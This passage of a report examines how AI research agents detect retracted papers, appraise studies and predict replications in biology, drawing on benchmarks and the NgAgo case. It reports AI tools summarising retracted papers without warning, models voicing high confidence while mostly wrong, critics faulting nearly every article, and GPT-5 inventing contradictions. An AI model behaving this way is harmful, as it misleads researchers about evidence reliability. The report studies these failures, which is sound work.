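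Labels in titles are useful, but an agent can't rely on them. Stade and Williams, in *Retraction without Traction*, point out that research agents mostly read metadata gathered by other services, which may lose the retraction notice. OpenAIRE, a large European catalogue of research, has no field for retractions, so its records can show a retraction only in the title, if at all. Even a correct flag may not be enough, since Tay found that two literature tools, scite and Primo, had flagged a retracted paper in their search results and then summarised it without a warning.

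Old copies of retracted papers also cause trouble. Authors post their papers on several websites, and *Moving open repositories out of the blind spot* reports that open repositories have no mechanism for updating a paper's status after it is retracted. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, describes a test of three AI tools on one retracted breast cancer paper. SciSpace offered what seemed to be the original PDF, without a retraction mark. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss one. Consensus gave no warning either, but linked to the publisher's page, which showed one. Elicit linked to a PDF with the retraction stamped on every page, but left the retraction out of its own summary.

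When a user uploads a PDF, the agent may not consult a database. Tay uploaded a retracted paper to several systems and asked for a summary, and none of them warned him that it had been retracted. They also gave no warning when he uploaded a version with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages, unless he asked directly whether the paper had been retracted. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, could have searched the web but didn't.

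Models can use a warning if it is clear and the question calls for it. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from European Union law, one with an error and one with the official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage carried a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. This task is easier than noticing a retraction stamp while summarising a biology paper, but the result suggests that supplying the label accounts for much of the improvement. Tay recommends that developers use ordinary software to extract the DOI from any uploaded PDF, look it up and add a warning if the paper has been retracted, so that the model doesn't have to notice the retraction itself.

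An agent has a harder task when it never sees the withdrawn paper and reads only later work that relies on it. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, counted 323,756 citations made after the cited paper's retraction, about a third of all citations to retracted papers with a usable date. Half of them came more than 614 days after the retraction. Some may discuss the retraction itself, but Gracia confirmed 24 late citations by reading them, and none mentioned the retraction, while 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Those 24 citations are too few to estimate a rate.

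Suppose a review averages four equally large trials of a treatment for joint pain, which found improvements of 1, 1, 2 and 12 points. The average is 4. If a journal then retracts the trial that found 12 points, the average of the others is about 1.3, and the treatment may no longer be worth having. Checking only whether the review has been retracted would miss this, so the agent also has to check each trial. If one has been retracted, the agent has to recalculate the result without it or treat the review's conclusion as doubtful.

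### What a perfect check would miss

Even an agent that checked every paper and reference could report only what journals had decided so far. The TIGIT paper was retracted after about nine years, and until then even a perfect check would have passed it.

Predicting such late retractions is difficult. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, examined 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. Using only the retractions known in January 2024, he tested whether papers that cited retracted work were more likely to be retracted by October 2026. The retraction rate was 0.035% for papers with no such reference and 0.27%, nearly eight times as high, for papers with one. But over 99% of the papers with one such reference had not been retracted, and 84% of the papers that were later retracted had cited no retracted work. In a test that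 started during a wave of retractions in late 2023, the journal's own retraction rate was a much better predictor. An agent could reasonably use either signal to decide which papers to read more closely, but discarding papers on that basis would exclude a great deal of good work.

Some of COPE's grounds for retraction, such as plagiarism and duplicate publication, leave the data sound, and journals use them fairly often. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in the training collection, the notices cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, compared with 27% for errors or unreliable results, 22% for a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 17% for problems with images. When a sound paper has been published twice, an agent loses real evidence if it discards both copies and counts the same experiment twice if it keeps both.

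One of the 15 papers in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues was a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted it because some participants had not been properly randomised, and published a reanalysis that reached much the same conclusion. An agent that discarded the trial would miss the corrected version. The agent should instead read the retraction notice to find out what went wrong, then decide whether the problem affects the result it needs.

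This skill is also hard to score because retractions are rare. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score of 1 minus the share of an agent's supporting citations that are retracted papers cited without a warning. An agent with 500 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.998. The paper acknowledges that an agent may score about this high without checking anything, and that the score is informative only on topics where retractions are concentrated. The score also weights all citations equally, so an agent that bases its main conclusion on the retracted paper gets the same score as one that cites it for a minor point.

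Most unreliable papers have no retraction notice. In the earlier example of 100 published methods, 20 of which work, suppose journals have retracted the paper for one of the 80 that fail. Excluding it raises the share of methods that work from 20% to 20.2%. If journals have retracted ten, the share rises to 22%. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and can catch a fabricated paper that looks flawless. But at least 70 failing methods remain, and the agent has to judge them from what the papers report.

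## Appraising the quality of a study

When a paper carries no warning, an agent can still examine how the team did the experiment. Suppose the cartilage laboratory finds a paper in which a growth supplement made cells multiply twice as fast. The agent should first look for a control, meaning cells from the same source grown at the same time and in the same way, but without the supplement. If the team compared its treated cells with figures from an older experiment, a new batch of nutrient broth could explain the faster growth. The agent should then check how many people the cells came from. Thirty dishes from one donor are thirty measurements of one person, and another person's cells may behave differently.

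The study also has to fit the question. An experiment with a low risk of bias may be of little use to a laboratory whose patients are in their seventies if the donors were teenagers.

Other cues are quicker to check, such as the journal's name, the number of citations and how confident the wording is. But a cue helps only if sound papers have it more often than unsound ones. If 60% of the sound papers on a topic are based on several donors and only 20% of the unsound ones are, finding several donors triples the odds that a paper is sound (60/20, like s/f for a filter). If 90% of sound papers and 80% of unsound ones are confidently worded, confident wording multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

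These numbers are invented. Real ones are scarce for laboratory biology, and the Brazilian project's comparison of safeguards such as blinding was too small to settle much. The value of prestige is also uncertain, because the cancer project repeated famous papers but none from obscure journals for comparison. Knowing the journal is still of some use, since its past retraction rate helped to predict later retractions.

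### Which cues sway a model

Early models often relied on cues unrelated to quality. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched each passage. For every model except GPT-4, the answer matched a passage more often when that passage closely resembled the question.

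The team then edited the passages. Adding the words "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, made a passage substantially more convincing. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone made no difference or made it less convincing. Ignoring the references may have been reasonable, because a language model had inserted them and they weren't evidence for the claim. But repeating the question made passages more convincing even though it added no evidence either.

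The models could not judge where a passage came from because Wan and colleagues had left out web addresses and dates. The models were also poor at describing their own preferences. Their ratings of how convincing each passage was had little to do with which passages they favored when answering.

Those models are several generations old. More recent ones can almost always identify the more reliable of two sources, but they vary widely in whether they act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past, disagreed about something like a schedule or an object's location. They then swapped the track records and left everything else the same, so a model that relied on track records should have switched its answer. They also varied whether the reports came from independent observations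 and whether the evidence fully identified the thing it described, which was their measure of quality. The last three columns show how far each change shifted the models' answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Swapping track records | Independence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
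| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The quality column comes closest to measuring how models appraise a study, and none of these models shifted by more than 12 points. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, which is similar to trusting a paper because of the laboratory it came from. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the scenarios had no correct answer and a partly missing label is a milder flaw than a missing control group. When the researchers added a trusted record that resolved the conflict, all six models were right at least 96% of the time.

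Developers can also change how much weight a model gives to a cue. Giving two mid-sized Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points, compared with only structuring the same evidence. A smaller model did not respond similarly. These tests did not involve biology, but they suggest that an agent's instructions should state how to use signs of quality as well as which ones to look for.

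### Explaining why experts rejected a study

The most direct public test of appraisal in biology is a set of 150 tasks about source quality in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 research tasks for AI systems. The team built the 150 tasks from 100 systematic reviews of medical questions, whose authors had listed the studies they excluded and the reasons. In each task, the model receives the review's research question and the identity of one excluded study, and must explain in its own words how the experts justified the exclusion. The team checked by hand that an expert could answer from the research question and the study's design alone.

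In an invented example, the review is about whether a stretching programme eases knee pain in people over 60, and everyone in the excluded study did the stretches. The correct answer would be that the study had no comparison group. Laurent and colleagues gave the models no checklist because real studies go wrong in ways that can't all be listed in advance. They wanted to know whether a model could notice the problem by itself.

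The paper shows its scores only in charts, but Edison Scientific's *SourceQuality* leaderboard, from the company that led the work, gives figures from March 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With a code tool and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.7% | 67.3% |

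Three of the five models did worse with the tool and extra effort. With 150 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, so all of these changes could be due to chance. It would not be surprising if the tool made no difference, since running code does little to help a model explain why a trial lacked a comparison group. The table doesn't show whether web search would help.

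The source-quality task looks fairly easy compared with some of the others. On Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, the best score was 90% for source quality, 45% for finding information in specialised databases and 37% for answering questions from papers' supplementary files. These results predate the current generation of models, which would probably score higher.

But every question states that a panel of experts found the study inappropriate, so the model only has to explain the rejection. A model that can find fault with any paper might therefore score as well as one that can tell good papers from bad, and the score can't be used to estimate s or f.

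Many of the exclusions may also have little to do with quality. Reviewers exclude excellent trials if the patients or treatment don't fit the review's question, and Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the task mixes relevance with scrutiny of methods. A model could answer some questions just by noticing that the review is about adults and the study is about children. A study can also have several faults, and a model could be marked wrong for naming a real one that the reviewers didn't record. Since systematic reviews also list the studies they include, someone could build a harder version that mixes included and excluded studies and asks the model to decide whether each was included before explaining why.

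### Critics that reject almost everything

After finding that three models seldom recognised retracted papers, Thelwall tested how they appraised articles without being told whether the work was sound. He gave them the full text of articles from eight journals, on subjects from agronomy to the humanities, and asked whether each article had any clear errors in the design or application of its methods. He told the models not to mention anything they were unsure about.

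All three models reported clear errors in most of the articles. Depending on the journal, the share was 58 to 86% for DeepSeek R1, 58 to 95% for GPT OSS 120B and 97 to 100% for Gemma 3. These figures exclude responses without a usable answer, which were common for DeepSeek. The share depended more on the model than on the journal, which is a bad sign because the models assessed the same articles.

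Thelwall checked the claimed errors in 30 articles by hand. Some claims were wrong, and others were correct but concerned trivial mistakes, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" instead of "decreasing". Only two articles had plausible serious errors, and both cases were too complex for him to be sure.

Some of the articles probably do have serious flaws, and nobody knows how many. But a critic that finds clear errors in about 99% of the healthcare articles, as Gemma 3 did, can't work as a filter even if most papers are bad. Suppose 20% of papers are sound and an agent discards every paper that such a critic faults. The agent would keep about 1% of the papers, so even if all of those were sound, it would have discarded about 95% of the sound ones. If the critic's choices were unrelated to soundness, the remaining papers would be no better on average than the original set.

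High accuracy can hide a critic's tendency to reject too much. If 80 of 100 methods fail, a critic that rejects all 100 is right 80% of the time but leaves the user with nothing to try. Such a critic could also do well on the LABBench2 task, where rejection is always the right verdict. A test should therefore include good papers and measure how often the critic accepts them.

The yes-or-no question probably made the models look worse, because a missing decimal point and a missing control group both count as a "yes". An agent could instead ask whether an error would change the conclusion, or rank the papers by how serious their errors are. Ranking would help even if the model were harsh on every paper, as long as it was harsher on the bad ones.

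### Models and experts on the same papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a more balanced test, in which models and experts appraised the same papers without knowing what the answer should be. Researchers in South Africa chose 24 papers on the unsettled question of whether a virus resembling one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts from a panel of seven judged each paper, using a questionnaire that typically took more than two hours to complete. A trainee with a background in statistics answered the questions that did not need specialist knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash filled in the same questionnaire.

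Experts disagree too, so the researchers did not treat any one expert's answers as correct. They measured how much the experts agreed with one another, then added each model as if it were another expert and checked whether agreement changed. Overall, the two GPT-5 models left it unchanged, while both Gemini models lowered it.

The Gemini models were too generous. One of the papers only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 on a list of criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. Thelwall's models made the opposite mistake, and both mistakes make a model less effective as a filter.

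The result for GPT-5 is encouraging, but 24 papers on one question are too few to show that it is as good as an expert. A model can also match the experts' ratings without giving the reasons behind them. GPT-5 tended to rate the evidence as slightly weaker than the experts did, yet the models were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. They often did not mention sample size. They tended to repeat the same limitations from paper to paper with small changes, though they sometimes included an important one that the experts had missed.

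The models had particular trouble finding contradictions within papers. The trainee had found 13, most of them minor. When the models read whole papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. When the researchers then showed the models only the passages containing the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical problems.

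The researchers attribute the difference to the length of the papers, so an agent might do better by checking a paper in pieces, with the methods beside the table they produced. But every passage in the second test contained a contradiction, so, as with LABBench2, the test could not measure how often the models would raise false alarms. When checking whole papers, GPT-5 found five real contradictions that the trainee had missed, but it also reported two others that it had misread or invented.

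### The wording of fraudulent papers

Checking for controls and adequate samples offers little protection against invented data, because a fraudster can describe a perfect experiment. The writing may still contain clues. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers, matched by journal and publication year. Most were biomedical. He used software to count different kinds of words and combined five measures into an index of obfuscation, meaning writing that is hard to assess because it is vague or full of jargon.

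The fraudulent papers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the obfuscation index. If one paper were picked at random from each group, the fraudulent one would score higher about 58% of the time. The fraudulent papers had more jargon, more abstract wording and more causal terms such as "because", and less positive language. They also used fewer adjectives, which accounted statistically for most of the difference in obfuscation. Markowitz suggests that people have less detail to give about research that didn't happen as described.

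The fraudulent papers were easier to read than the genuine ones, which contradicted the theory and an earlier, smaller study. Markowitz speculates that paper mills may write in a simple, formulaic style. If so, the signs of fraud change with the methods of producing it, and an agent that learned those signs from old papers could be looking for the wrong ones.

The five measures alone classified 60.7% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A statistical model with over 100 language measures reached 71.6%, and the best approach, which used individual words and pairs of words, reached 75.6%.

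These accuracies come from a collection in which half the papers were fraudulent. The model with 71.6% accuracy caught 75.1% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the genuine ones. In a field where 200 of 10,000 papers are fraudulent, it would flag about 150 of the fraudulent papers and 3,136 genuine ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged papers would be fraudulent. Discarding every flagged paper would reduce the share of fraud from 2% to 0.7%, but would also throw away almost a third of the genuine papers.

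Markowitz himself considers the method too inaccurate to identify new cases of fraud. It was also trained only on detected fraud, and some of the supposedly genuine papers may be fraudulent.

He found a more useful difference in data sharing. The odds that a fraudulent paper provided open data were about 37% of the odds for a genuine one. The absence of shared data proves little, since many honest authors don't share theirs either. But when a paper does include its data, an agent can recalculate the results and check them against the published ones.

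## Predicting which published results and methods will work

Researchers who have read a paper on growing cartilage cells may want any of three predictions from an agent. The first is whether the finding will replicate, meaning that another team repeating the comparison will also see healthier cells in low oxygen. The second is what a new experiment will show, such as how fast cells from 70-year-old donors will multiply in low oxygen. The third is whether the written method will work, meaning that a technician who follows it will end up with living cartilage cells.

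A paper can have a false finding but a working method, or the reverse. If a paper reports that cells grow best at a particular oxygen level, but they grow equally well at any level, the finding is false and the method still works. Or the finding may be true but the method useless to anyone else, because the paper leaves out how densely to seed the cells. A company choosing a drug target mainly needs to know whether a finding holds. A novice who only wants to grow the cells needs to know whether the method works, so predicting that probably matters most for uplift.

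### Evidence for each prediction

The best evidence for a finding is a successful test by an independent laboratory. Suppose 40% of the findings in a field are true, and that within five years other laboratories report success with half of the true ones and, by chance or error, with 10% of the false ones. A reported success raises the probability that a finding is true from 40% to 77%. If nobody reports success, the probability falls only to 27%, because many true findings never get a second test. These numbers are invented, but the absence of a reported success will usually be weaker evidence against a finding than a success is for it.

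To find such reports, an agent has to read what later papers say when they cite the original. A citation count combines papers that report a successful repeat, papers that report a failed one, and papers that only mention the work in their introduction. The agent also has to check that the later work is independent. A second paper from the same group is weaker evidence than one from an unrelated group, and even unrelated groups can make the same mistake if they bought the same impure reagent.

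The most convincing evidence that a method works is often a paper that used it to study something else. For example, a team that used a published protocol to grow cartilage cells for a drug test had no stake in the protocol, and its experiment depended on the cells surviving. If nobody has reused the method, the agent can check whether the description includes quantities, timings, catalogue numbers, and a way to tell if each step has worked.

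A complete description still doesn't guarantee success. In the cancer project, reviewers approved detailed replication plans for 29 papers, but the laboratories never finished the work on 11 of them. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that four of the 11 replications stopped without producing any results, and that technical or methodological trouble left most of the others incomplete.

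To predict the result of a new experiment, an agent needs to know the results of the most similar earlier experiments and roughly how much the measurement normally varies. Shared data helps because it shows how much results differed between donors or animals, which a published average doesn't show.

### How well cancer researchers predicted replications

People are not very good at predicting replications, at least in cancer biology. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) surveyed 138 experts and 58 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers about the first six mouse experiments that the cancer project planned to repeat. Each person's survey covered three of the experiments and included the figure showing each original result, with links to the original papers and the replication plans.

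On average, the forecasters gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large as the original. The gap between these forecasts shows why a prediction has to specify what counts as success. Nosek and Errington (2017) point out in *Making sense of replications* that it is hard to define the "same" result.

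Five of the replications had reported results by the time of the study, and none met either criterion. The sixth also found no significant effect. Shan, Fung and colleagues (2017), in *Replication Study*, tested a leukaemia drug in mice and found a median survival of 18.5 days with the drug and 19 without it. In the original experiment, the drug extended median survival from 14 days to 21, the day the experiment ended.

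If each of the six replications had an independent 75% chance of success, all six would fail only about once in 4,000 times. With a 40% chance, about the rate the project eventually found for positive results, all six would fail about 5% of the time. A forecaster who ignored the papers' details and predicted 40% for each replication would have beaten the typical expert, though nobody knew that rate at the time.

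Knowing the subject didn't make forecasts more accurate. Experts were more optimistic about papers close to their own work, giving a probability of 75% or more in 63% of those forecasts, compared with 51% of their other forecasts. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Researchers whose papers were highly cited did somewhat better, but experts as a group did not clearly outperform the trainees.

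Benjamin and colleagues offer two main explanations. The forecasters may have trusted the original results too much, or they may have underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's experiment. The second explanation has some support, because the two replications whose methods drew the most criticism had the second and third highest forecasts. The experts apparently didn't anticipate the practical problems.

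The leukaemia experiment shows how hard it is to tell a false finding from a method that doesn't transfer. The mice could not tolerate the original dose, so Shan and colleagues used two-thirds of it, and the disease took five weeks to become detectable instead of three. Either difference might explain why the drug did not benefit the mice. In dishes, however, the drug stopped the growth of the expected type of leukaemia cell and spared another type, as the original paper had reported. An agent that judged the paper only as a whole would have been wrong about part of it.

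The forecasting study provides little evidence about whether people can tell good experiments from bad ones, because every replication failed and there were no successes for a good judge to rate as more likely. The sample was also selective, since only about 6% of the invited experts took part.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

BrainBench, a neuroscience test that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, gave an early sign that AI might beat people at predicting results. They took abstracts of recent papers, made a copy of each with the result changed, and asked language models and human experts which version was real. The models, which are now long out of date, were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the experts and 50% for guessing.

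Choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from scratch. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task with 405 questions about experiments, half in biology and the rest in physics and chemistry. Each question describes what the researchers did and measured, then asks what they found. All the experiments come from papers published after March 2025, so that the models could not have learned the results in training.

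In one question, researchers gave food puzzles to two species of capuchin monkey, and the model has to choose which species shared space more peacefully and solved more puzzles. In another, rats with damaged tendons received one of two gels, and the model has to predict the difference in a healing score to within a point. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a number or a written answer. The models could not search the web, because they might have found the papers there.

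These are the biology scores of four of the strongest models. For the scores in the second column, the models also received background facts that experts had chosen as useful.

| Model | Description of the experiment only | With background facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 25.8% |

Human experts, working in their own subfields, scored 23.2% on the biology questions without the background facts. With about 200 biology questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the test can't distinguish the models from one another or from the experts. Random guesses on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn about 10%.

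The experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Both rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Across all three sciences, the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Their confidence ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy. On the biology questions, Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence at 4.4 out of 5 on average and was wrong three times out of four.

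This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A laboratory can use a forecaster who is usually wrong, as long as the forecaster knows which 10% of the answers to trust and isn't equally sure of everything. The models did better on the questions that experts had rated as feasible, so for now a biologist could use an expert's judgement of the question to decide whether to rely on the model's answer.

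Sehwag and colleagues also had the models write their own background facts before answering. This usually made their answers less accurate. The experts' facts helped, even when tests showed that the models already had most of that knowledge, so the models were selecting poorly from what they had. An agent that starts by summarising a topic from memory could have the same problem, though an agent that can search might find better material.

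All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard lists the same models. Current models would probably score higher, but their calibration is harder to predict because the stronger models in the test were not noticeably better calibrated than the weaker ones.

A high score on either benchmark also would not show that a model can tell which findings are true, because both treat the published result as the correct answer. If a paper reports a drug effect that nobody can repeat, a model that correctly predicts no effect is marked wrong. Journals favour positive results, so a model can improve its score by learning that papers usually report that the treatment worked, which would make it worse at judging which papers to believe.

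### Agents that redo the statistics

Two recent projects come closer to testing whether AI systems can check findings, but both concern social and behavioural science, and neither involves forecasting.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 published claims that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty had replicated and 19 had not. Each agent had to extract the details of the original study, search for suitable new data, plan and run an analysis, and decide whether the claim held up. The researchers supplied the new data for the analysis so that a failed search wouldn't affect the later steps.

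An agent running on GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 77% of the claims, compared with 67% for o3, 62% for GPT-4o and 49% for GPT-5-mini. An agent that declared every claim replicated would have scored 51%. With 39 claims, GPT-5's score could easily be off by 13 points. The agents ran code well but were poor at finding data. GPT-5 found at least one necessary source for 12 of 19 studies, and all the necessary sources for only three. Code that ran without errors didn't always lead to the right verdict. Agents had fewer crashes when they translated the original code into another programming language, but the translation sometimes changed the result.

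The agents in this test saw the new data before reaching a verdict, so their task was closer to reading the results of a replication than to predicting them. A biologist deciding which of five drug targets to pursue has no new data yet, and getting it is the expensive part of the work.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, they gave it the claim, the paper and a dataset, usually the original one, and told it to test the claim with its own code. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 80% of those, but its effect estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of theirs in only 24%.

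Human analysts had also reanalysed the data for 82 of the studies, and they came that close to the original estimate in 28% of cases, compared with 40% for the model. Competent analysts make different choices about which participants to include and what to adjust for, and those choices change the estimate.

The model did almost as well when it saw only the paper's abstract, coming very close to the original estimate in 22% of cases. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model worked mainly from the claim and the structure of the data, so its success doesn't show that it can follow or judge a written method.

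Reanalysing old data can catch a miscalculation or a conclusion that depends on one odd choice, but unlike repeating the experiment, it can't catch errors made before the data were recorded. The fruit fly experiments with impure lipopolysaccharide would have passed, because the flies really did respond and the fault was in the reagent. In much of biology, an agent couldn't attempt a reanalysis, because usable data are rarely public, as the cancer project found in its own field.

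### Finding a planted error

Public tests are weakest at covering predictions about whether a written method will work. The closest test is a set of 125 protocol questions in LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues hired biologists to take laboratory protocols from a public collection or their own files and introduce into each one an error serious enough to cause an unmistakable bad result. Each question describes the bad result and asks which step caused it. The model has to name a single important error in its own words, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes in case one is right. In some questions, it has to find the error in the published document, such as a PDF.

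In an invented example, the model receives a protocol for keeping human cartilage cells at 27°C and a question in which the cells barely divided over two weeks. Human cells normally grow at 37°C, so the model should identify the temperature as the problem.

People at the bench spend a lot of time working out why a protocol failed, and an agent that finds the cause in a minute can save them weeks. But a model can be very good at this without being able to predict which published methods will fail. In the test, the model learns at the start that the protocol failed and what the failure looked like, which someone choosing between protocols doesn't know. As with the source-quality questions, a model that finds fault with everything could still score well.

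The planted error is also visible in the text, as a wrong number or instruction in a protocol that otherwise makes sense, so a model can find it by comparing each step with normal practice. But a published method can fail even if every statement in it is correct. The authors may have left out a step that everyone in their laboratory does by habit, their cells may have been unusually hardy, or the supplier may have changed the nutrient broth since. A model can't find these causes by reading the paper if nobody recorded them.

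A more relevant test would use unaltered protocols that several laboratories had tried, some successfully and some not, and have the model estimate the probability that each would work. The Brazilian project produced roughly this kind of result, since its laboratories worked from the published articles alone. Those results are now public, however, and might be in a model's training data, so an uncontaminated test would need replications that are still under way.

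### NgAgo before and after its retraction

The evidence about a claim can change a lot in a year. In May 2016, a Chinese group led by Chunyu Han reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that NgAgo, a protein from a salt-loving microbe, could edit genes in human cells, that is, change their DNA at a chosen place. The standard gene-editing tool, Cas9, can cut only next to certain short stretches of DNA, but NgAgo appeared to have no such limit. Han's group reported success at all 47 places it tried, with efficiencies of 21 to 41% at various targets.

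A reader at that point had some reason for optimism because the journal was respected, the effect was large, and the 47 targets seemed to rule out a fluke. But all 47 came from one laboratory using one way of detecting edits, so a single mistake could have affected them all. Nobody else had used the method. The new claim was more surprising because a related protein from another microbe was known to cut DNA only above 65°C, far too hot for human cells.

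None of this showed that the claim was false, so an agent that rejected it outright would have been guessing. In May 2016, the sensible advice was to try NgAgo on a small scale, alongside Cas9 for comparison, and not to base a thesis on it yet. Many laboratories were more eager. In the journal editorial *NgAgo*, published that November, Zhang (2016) described broad enthusiasm among scientists who wanted new editing tools.

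The failures were public by then. *Questions about NgAgo* (Burgess, Cheng and colleagues, 2016), a letter with 20 signatories, included data from eight laboratories that had repeated one of the original paper's main experiments, in the same type of human cell and on the same genes, and found no editing. Some signatories first made their own version of the NgAgo gene, then switched to the DNA that Han's group supplied.

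How much such failures should lower an agent's estimate that a method works depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the agent initially gave the method a 50% chance of working. If the method works, a competent laboratory might still fail at first 30% of the time, and if it doesn't, every laboratory fails. One failure would then lower the probability to 23%, and eight independent failures would lower it to less than 0.01%. But the laboratories might have shared a problem, such as a missing detail in the published protocol. Even if the agent counted the eight failures as only two independent tests, the probability would fall to about 8%.

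The agent would also have to weigh the replies. Han said the work needed "superb experimental skills" and later added that bacteria or similar contaminants in the cells could stop NgAgo from working. Burgess and colleagues answered that the published protocol had no especially difficult steps, and that several of them had tested their cells for one common contaminant beforehand. Some had sent researchers to Han's laboratory, but those researchers were not allowed to do the editing experiments in mammalian cells. Han also cited a news report as confirmation that the method worked. An agent that counted sources on each side might have given that report the same weight as a laboratory's data.

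The signatories had joined the letter because their experiments had failed, so an agent should also have searched for laboratories that had succeeded. It could have found people who had reproduced part of the work, including the signatories themselves, who confirmed that NgAgo dimmed a fluorescent protein in cells. Han had said others should reproduce this result first. But the signatories found no sign that NgAgo had changed the DNA, which was the original explanation for the dimming, and suggested that it might be acting on RNA or that the procedure had stressed the cells.

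Stronger evidence followed in the spring of 2017. Javidi-Parsijani, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *No evidence of genome editing activity from Natronobacterium gregoryi Argonaute (NgAgo)*, tested NgAgo and a form of Cas9 side by side in human cells. Cas9 edited the DNA efficiently and NgAgo did not, even though the cells were producing the NgAgo protein. Cas9's success made it hard to attribute NgAgo's failure to poor laboratory technique or a test that couldn't detect edits. A month later, Khin, Lowe and colleagues (2017), in *No evidence for genome editing in mouse zygotes*, reported no successful editing in more than 100 fertilised mouse eggs.

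*Nature Biotechnology* retracted the paper in August 2017, which added very little for anyone who had followed the failures. An agent that relied only on retraction notices would have accepted the claim for 15 months, including almost nine months after eight laboratories had published their negative results. Citation counts would have misled it too, because a citation that warns about a paper counts the same as one that endorses it. One early review, *DNA-guided genome editing using structure-guided endonucleases*, described the "tremendous excitement" about NgAgo and then warned that reproducibility was a problem.

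O'Geen, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Unexpected binding behaviors of bacterial Argonautes in human cells*, found that NgAgo did not meaningfully attach to its targets on human chromosomes, further evidence against using it to edit them. But the retraction did not show that the protein does nothing. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Prokaryotic Argonaute Protein from Natronobacterium gregoryi Requires RNAs To Activate*, found that it could cut DNA in bacteria. *Efficient manipulation of gene expression using Natronobacterium gregoryi Argonaute in zebrafish* cites earlier work in which NgAgo reduced the activity of two genes in fish embryos, apparently without cutting anything.

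An agent therefore has to track which claim each NgAgo experiment tested, and in which organism. It would lose some apparently sound biology if it discarded every paper about NgAgo after 2017. But if it took the bacterial result as vindication, it would send a laboratory back to a method that doesn't edit human cells.

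## Detecting contradictory findings

Papers reporting failed attempts to repeat the NgAgo experiments were easy to find because their titles named the protein. Most contradictions in biology are harder to spot. Two groups can report opposite results without citing each other, so a reader of one paper may never learn of the other. A paper can also make dozens of claims, and a thorough check would compare each one with the rest of the literature.

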